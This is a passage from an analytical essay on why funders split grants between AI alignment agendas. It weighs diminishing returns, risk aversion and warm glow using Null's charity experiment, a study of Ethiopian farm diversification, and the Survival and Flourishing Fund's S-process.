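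Only 14 participants ended up giving everything to whichever of their preferred charities had the highest rate. Another 62 moved some of their money towards higher rates, 23 moved some towards lower ones, and 44 changed nothing. Null left out the 44, because they might not have been paying attention, and found that the rest gave up matching funds worth about 25% of their gifts over the two decisions.

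The next decisions gave each charity an independent 20% chance of not receiving its matching funds. Participants who responded by spreading their gifts more evenly, even when that meant giving up a higher match rate, showed signs of risk aversion. Participants could also choose a guaranteed match of 37.5¢ over an 80% chance of 50¢. The uncertain match is worth 40¢ on average, so a risk-neutral donor would refuse the guarantee.

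Of the 89 participants whom Null classified as splitting inefficiently, about a third showed risk aversion, 18 by how they spread their gifts and another 11 by buying the guarantee. Null attributes the behaviour of the other 60 to warm glow. These donors gave up about a third of the value of their gifts, compared with a fifth for the risk-averse donors.

The published version supports a weaker conclusion. Its abstract keeps the 25% figure but gives no shares for the two motives, citing only "suggestive evidence" that both are important. This caution seems right, because Null identified warm glow by the absence of risk aversion. For more than half of the 60, the only evidence of that absence is that they turned down the guarantee, which a mildly risk-averse donor might also do. Over 80% of those who gave to several charities had divided their gift equally, perhaps only because an equal split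 is an easy rule to follow. Of the 14 who had followed the highest match rate, half spread their money once the match became risky, so some of the donors who looked most like risk-neutral altruists were cautious.

The experiment could also err in the other direction. It couldn't show whether a risk-averse donor felt warm glow as well, so Null treats the 60 as a minimum. In a repeat with 191 mostly student participants, who could keep the money they didn't give away, slightly more than half of the inefficient splitters fell into the warm-glow group. They gave up about 30% of the value of their gifts. The mix of motives therefore depends on who is giving, and neither group closely resembles the staff of a research foundation.

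The risk aversion in the experiment is probably difference-making risk aversion, since spreading $100 does not noticeably reduce the risk to the world's poor.

In a final decision, two charities had a rate of $1.50 and one had a rate of $3, but participants didn't know which was which unless they spent $5 of their gift to find out. Counting the gifts themselves, dividing $30 equally without the information would yield $90, while spending $5 on it and giving the remaining $25 to the best charity would yield $100. Buying the information would have paid off for 140 people, but only 58 of them bought it. Risk aversion can't explain why the other 82 didn't, since the information reduces risk.

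Warm glow could explain why participants refused to pay for information about what their gifts would achieve, but so could poor arithmetic. When Null offered a similar choice about the participants' own profits, 40% of those who would have gained from the information turned it down. In the published version, Null notes that this casts doubt on reading the refusals as a lack of interest in what gifts achieve. A refusal would be stronger evidence of that lack of interest if it came from a foundation with analysts on its staff. A funder who splits money between two alignment agendas to raise expected progress should want a cheap study that could show one of them to be much better.

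Null's matching rates suggest that any foundation could ask its trustees how they would split the budget if someone added 50¢ to every dollar it gives to A. A funder with diminishing returns on the square-root curves would move from $8m and $2m to $8.6m and $1.4m, and a risk-averse funder would move to $8.9m and $1.1m. A funder motivated by warm glow, who only enjoys having two programmes of a certain size, would not change the split. The question can therefore identify warm glow, but it barely distinguishes diminishing returns from risk aversion. Telling those two apart would take a question about variance.

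### Dividing the gain from diversified farms

Null could set the returns on each gift, but farmers and research funders only partly know their returns. In *On the Role of Risk Versus Economies of Scope in Farm Diversification*, Chavas and Di Falco (2012) therefore estimated farmers' returns from harvests, using 1,922 observations of farm households in the Amhara region of Ethiopia between 2000 and 2005. The main crops were teff (a local grain), wheat, sorghum, barley and beans, and most families ate what they grew.

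Chavas and Di Falco compared one large farm growing all five crops with five more specialised farms producing the same total. The large farm was three times the size of the average farm in the data. Each specialised farm grew 80% of the large farm's output of one crop and 5% of its output of each of the others. The gain from diversifying is the large farm's certainty equivalent minus the sum of the five specialised farms' certainty equivalents. Part of this gain comes from higher expected income and the rest from a lower charge for risk.

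| Source of the gain | Estimate (birr) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income: crops raise one another's productivity | 1,364 | 219 |
| Expected income: scale | 223 | 973 |
| Expected income: concavity | −1,247 | 267 |
| **All expected income** | **339** | 901 |
| Risk: variance | 199 | 825 |
| Risk: skewness | 605 | 44 |
| **All risk** | **805** | not reported |
| **Total gain** | **1,144** | not reported |

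The total was worth about $137 at the time, with around 30% coming from expected income and 70% from reduced risk. Most of the benefit from reduced risk came from limiting very bad harvests rather than from lowering variance. Exposure to such harvests lowers *skewness*, which measures how lopsided the possible results are. A funder who judged the risk of its grants by variance alone might overlook the same benefit.

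A production reason for diversifying need not be diminishing returns. In the expected-income part, the concavity term would be positive if each crop's returns diminished in the way that favours mixing, but it is large and negative, so on its own it would favour specialising. The farms gained from mixing crops because each crop made the others more productive, though the concavity effect nearly cancelled this gain. Two alignment agendas could help each other in a similar way, for instance if interpretability tools made it easier to test oversight methods. A funder who split money between them for that reason should check whether they still help each other, even if neither has run out of good projects.

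The 339 birr from expected income is much smaller than its standard error, so the true figure could easily be zero or over 1,000 birr, and the variance part is no more certain. Chavas and Di Falco put the total gain of 1,144 birr at 17% of the average farm's expected revenue. That percentage doesn't match their other figures, since the gain is 59% of the 1,936 birr they report for an average farm and about 20% of three times that amount.

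The division between income and risk also depends on how risk-averse they assumed farmers to be. They gave every farmer constant relative risk aversion, because most people mind a gamble of a given size less as they get richer, and set the coefficient at 2, because most estimates lie between 1 and 4. Their formula for the risk charge multiplies the variance term by a/2 and the skewness term by a(a + 1)/6, where a is the coefficient. With the same harvests, the reduction in risk would be worth only 301 birr, or 47% of the total gain, if the coefficient were 1, and about 2,416 birr, or 88%, if it were 4.

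Chavas and Di Falco measured what the farms gained from diversifying, which may not be why the farmers diversified. A family that grew five crops because it wanted to eat five different foods would have gained just as much.

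## What published alignment funding decisions rest on

Some funders publish how they decide as well as what they give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to organisations that work on humanity's long-term survival. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), it recommended $34.33m that year in nearly 90 awards. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29m of this as AI and $2.5m as biosecurity. The AI total includes policy groups and journalism, so it covers much more than alignment research.

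### How SFF divides its money

SFF calls its method the S-process, where the "S" stands for simulation. A panel of recommenders, twelve in 2025, reads the applications. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In an early version of the app, recommenders set the curve by choosing three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which another dollar would be useless, and how much the curve bends between those points. The app doesn't allow a curve to rise as funding increases.

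Tallinn also draws curves, but his show how much he values giving each recommender another dollar to direct. The algorithm then hands out the budget in small steps, which participants have described as $1,000 each. At each step, it picks the recommender who is currently highest on Tallinn's curves and gives the money to the application that is highest on that recommender's curves. It then moves down those curves and repeats until the money runs out. Recommenders revise their curves as they talk to one another, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

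Suppose two recommenders direct $300,000 each and consider three applicants. Every curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $1m.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar, according to recommender 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| First dollar, according to recommender 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Grant under the S-process | $300,000 | $300,000 | nothing |
| Grant if they averaged their curves | $153,000 | $153,000 | $294,000 |

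C is the only applicant that both recommenders like, and it gets nothing. SFF intends this because it wants to fund things that excite at least one recommender. In 2025 it recommended $667,000 for a biotechnology company, Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned the recommendation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received 97% of its $1.6m from the three recommenders on a track about AI and freedom. SFF also includes a simulated recommender that uses the average of everybody's curves, which would favour C. This simulated recommender directed about a tenth of the money.

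Funding projects that a single panel member strongly favours protects SFF against the shared blind spots that worried McCluskey. It also responds to uncertainty about which approach will work, since panel members with different theories of the problem each fund their favourites. But the protection depends on how much their views differ.

### What a falling curve can hide

The S-process builds in diminishing or constant returns, because its marginal value curves can fall or stay flat but never rise. It therefore can't represent an agenda that needs $3m before it produces anything. Some charity evaluators prefer to ask what specific new hires would do, and find that a later hire sometimes does more good than earlier spending, for example by bringing in a new group of donors. An S-process recommender could only approximate such a case with a flat curve.

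The curves don't represent risk separately, but a recommender can account for risk when drawing them. The risk-averse funder in the running example would draw two straight falling lines, 1.3 − 0.05x for A and 1 − 0.05y for B. An otherwise identical risk-neutral funder whose returns diminish at that rate would draw the same lines, so even someone who could see every curve in the app couldn't tell the two funders apart.

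If A and B succeed or fail together, the value of the next $1m in A is 1.3 − 0.05(x + y), which depends on B's grant as well as A's. A recommender who draws one curve per applicant can't represent this dependence. They can use the curves to account for a dislike of variance if the applicants' results are independent, but not to calculate whether one grant hedges another.

For the same reason, the algorithm can't distinguish substitutes from complements. In an earlier example, agendas A and B would both succeed eventually, A slightly faster, and one success was enough. The best plan gave A all $10m, for a 95.0% chance of success. If a recommender bases each agenda's curve only on that agenda's chance of success, the algorithm gives $4.9m to A and $5.1m to B, and the overall chance of success falls to 93.6%. Recommenders see simulated results before they finish, so a careful one could lower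 B's curve by hand once A looked well funded.

The curves also describe individual organisations, whereas the case for splitting money between agendas depends on how returns fall across a whole agenda. If ten interpretability groups each have a steep curve, the algorithm will spread money over all ten, and it has no rule favouring an eleventh group that works on scalable oversight. Any spread across agendas has to come from the recommenders' judgments.

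### How much weight the curves can bear

A diminishing-returns argument needs accurate curves. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the 2026 recommenders, complains that colleagues often misunderstood the curves they drew. One experienced recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7m. After the writer objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A commenter who thought they might be that recommender said the limit had made more sense in context, but agreed with the post.

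Such a limit can create a split by itself. Suppose a recommender directs $1.7m, and the first dollar is worth 10 in A and 6 in B. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1.7m in both areas, the algorithm gives $1.06m to A and $0.64m to B. If A could actually use up to $5m, the value of additional dollars there would fall more slowly, and A should get the full $1.7m.

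Applicants can also influence the curves. A recommender in an earlier round, which distributed $9.6m, pointed out that organisations could get more by claiming to have room for more. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10, the value falls in a straight line to zero at the most the applicant can use, and the recommender stops when the next dollar is worth 4. An applicant who can use $200,000 gets $120,000, and one who persuades the recommender that it can use $400,000 gets $240,000. The same recommender reported that anybody on the panel, given the whole $9.6m, would have returned a substantial part of it because there were too few good places to put it. By this account, people who had read the applications thought returns were falling fast at the time, though together they nearly managed to spend everything.

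Staff at the company that runs SFF disputed some of the post's details. They said, for example, that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 applications and could divide the rest among themselves. The staff didn't dispute the point about the curves. So when an SFF grant stops at a certain amount, returns may diminish there, or someone may have left a number too low.

### What SFF would do with a larger budget

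*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes the recommender's job as setting out what they would do with every possible budget. The budget test needs this information, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published some of it. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF reran the same curves with an extra $5m and an extra $15m.

| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Extra, if the budget rose by $5m | Extra, if the budget rose by $15m |
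|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (forecasts of AI) | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| FAR AI (technical safety research) | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR (tests of what AI models can do) | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Timaeus (interpretability research) | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |

MIRI received 4.7% of the original money but would get only 0.6% of the next $5m, while METR's share would rise from 1.6% to 4.4%. If returns had followed square-root curves, these shares would have stayed constant. The recommenders must have believed that MIRI, unlike METR, was close to the point where more money would achieve little.

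This shows that the allocation responds to the curves but not why the curves fall, because risk aversion of the kind in the running example also changes the shares as a budget grows. The last column is even weaker evidence. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders ran out after the first extra $5m, so SFF divided the other $10m among the recommenders in proportion, and most of METR's $1.21m comes from that part.

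An outsider can learn more by asking a recommender directly why a particular curve falls where it does, since SFF allows recommenders to publish their own curves. An answer like "They would run out of people worth hiring" is about returns, while "I didn't want too much riding on one group" is about risk.

The same question applies to Tallinn's curves. SFF estimated in advance that its freedom and fairness tracks would each direct $2m to $4m, but the freedom track directed $13.99m and the fairness track $1.8m. Each had three recommenders, so a freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much on average as a fairness recommender. Tallinn evidently didn't spread his trust evenly to be safe. He may still have limited how much the most persuasive recommenders could direct, either because he thought their later choices would be weaker or because he didn't want to rely too heavily on them.

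### Money the curves don't rank

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20m to $40m in 2026 across a main round and three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It estimates $2m to $4m for each theme. Separate recommenders judge each theme round and see only that round's applications, so the algorithm never compares the value of the last dollar given to climate with that of the last dollar given to AI.

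SFF says it runs the theme rounds to diversify the types of organisations it funds and to expand into new causes. Diminishing returns could justify this if the main round were running short of good applications. So could a belief that these causes deserve support for their own sake, which is unrelated to returns or risk. Tallinn could settle much of this with the last-dollar test, by comparing the last $1m in the climate round with another $1m in the main round.

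About 28% of SFF's 2025 money was pledged to match other donations. MIRI had $215,000 guaranteed and could claim another $1,392,000 only by raising the same amount elsewhere. With diminishing returns this looks backwards, because MIRI gets more from SFF when it has raised more elsewhere and needs the money less. The pledge makes sense if it brings in enough new donations, and SFF's algorithm counts the outside money an organisation has to raise. SFF also wants the organisations it supports to have several sources of income. That reduces their risk of collapse, which a risk-neutral funder can value too.

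*SFF is very suboptimal* argues that recommenders take too little account of what Good Ventures, a much larger foundation, would otherwise fund. According to the post, Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to leave it the organisations it fully funds and to support good projects that it won't fund. An outsider who applied the test about other funders' gifts, and saw SFF backing the same organisations as Good Ventures, might conclude that SFF's donors wanted successes of their own. The post's explanation is that the software doesn't bring the issue to recommenders' attention and nobody trains them to look for it.

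### A tool with a separate setting for risk

The Portfolio Builder from Rethink Priorities separates diminishing returns from risk aversion, which an SFF curve combines. In its worked example, a little risk aversion was enough to move the whole budget from preventing existential catastrophe to global health and animal welfare. The example modeled this risk aversion by applying Buchak's rule, with a "power" of 1.54, to the difference the money makes.

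A power of 2 corresponds to r(p) = p², so 1.54 is a milder form of caution. It treats an even chance as if it were 34%, compared with 25% under p². But it discounts small chances severely, counting a 1% chance as about 0.08% and a 0.1% chance as 0.0024%, a 42nd of its real size. A setting that looks modest can therefore take all the money away from existential risk when the user already thinks the odds of success are poor. Rethink Priorities notes that some cautious rules put all the money back into existential risk when its assumed payoff is multiplied by 10 or 100.

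Under expected value, the tool recommends the single cause for many different cost curves, because the assumed payoff from preventing a catastrophe is so large. We can infer little from that result about how to divide a budget already committed to alignment. Two alignment agendas aim at the same payoff, so the rate at which returns diminish could easily determine the split between them, as it does in the running example.

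The tool also assumes that causes succeed or fail independently, which is reasonable when comparing malaria nets with AI safety. Rethink Priorities urges caution when comparing charities within one cause, because their outcomes probably aren't independent. If two alignment agendas rest on the same idea, the tool would therefore overstate how much a cautious funder gains by splitting money between them. It also doesn't account for what other funders are doing.

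A user may choose a cautious setting without disliking risk. In introducing the tool, Rethink Priorities suggests that someone who accepts expected value in principle might still use another rule in practice, because people make mistakes when they estimate odds. A foundation that discounted every 0.1% chance because it distrusted its own estimates would behave like a risk-averse one, but better evidence about the odds should change its grants much more than the risk-averse foundation's.

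In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which works along the same lines. For each of eight recipient funds, including one for AI safety, it estimates how quickly returns fall and scores the results under eight attitudes to risk. It then combines several moral outlooks that disagree about, for example, how much animals count. Rethink Priorities justifies diversifying by both diminishing returns and moral uncertainty. Moral uncertainty is separate from both diminishing returns and risk aversion, since a funder can be certain what every grant will achieve and still be unsure how much the results matter.

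The split assumes a budget of $200m, and the fund applies it to every donation. Whether that is right for a smaller pool depends on why the money is split. A funder facing square-root returns would want the same proportions at any budget. The risk-averse funder in the running example divides $20m into $13m for A and $7m for B, but gives the whole of a $5m budget to A. Applying the $20m proportions to the $5m budget would send B $1.75m that this funder would rather give to A, unless other donors were supplying the rest of the $20m.

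### Two funders that start from research areas

Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, was one of the first large funders to write about these questions. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure if their expected value was high enough, which is a risk-neutral position on individual grants. The same year, it said it supported several causes at once because several views of what matters most seemed plausible, and it expected returns to diminish rapidly if it put all its money behind one of them.

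Those statements concern the whole foundation. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research, planning to spend about $40m, or more if the proposals were good enough. This suggests a minimum standard for the last dollar, which a funder should have if returns diminish. The number of areas could also reflect diminishing returns, or doubt about which areas will work. Risk aversion seems the least likely explanation, given what the foundation has written about failure, but it could still apply to the programme as a whole. A risk-neutral funder would drop half the areas if that lowered the expected risk of catastrophe, even if it made it more likely that none of the grants achieved anything, so one could ask the foundation's staff whether they would do the same.

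The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15m. It invites proposals from fields as different as computational complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Diminishing returns are a good reason to fund several fields, since each has its own experts and a complexity theorist can't easily do a cognitive scientist's work. Doubt about which field holds the answer would justify the same spread, and so would a government's wish to avoid a programme that produces no results.

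Here the most informative question is what the institute should do if it learns that two of its fields rest on the same assumption about future AI systems, and so would succeed or fail together. If it funds both because each has only a few good researchers, it should continue. If it funds the second in case the first fails, it should move that money to a field that doesn't share the assumption.
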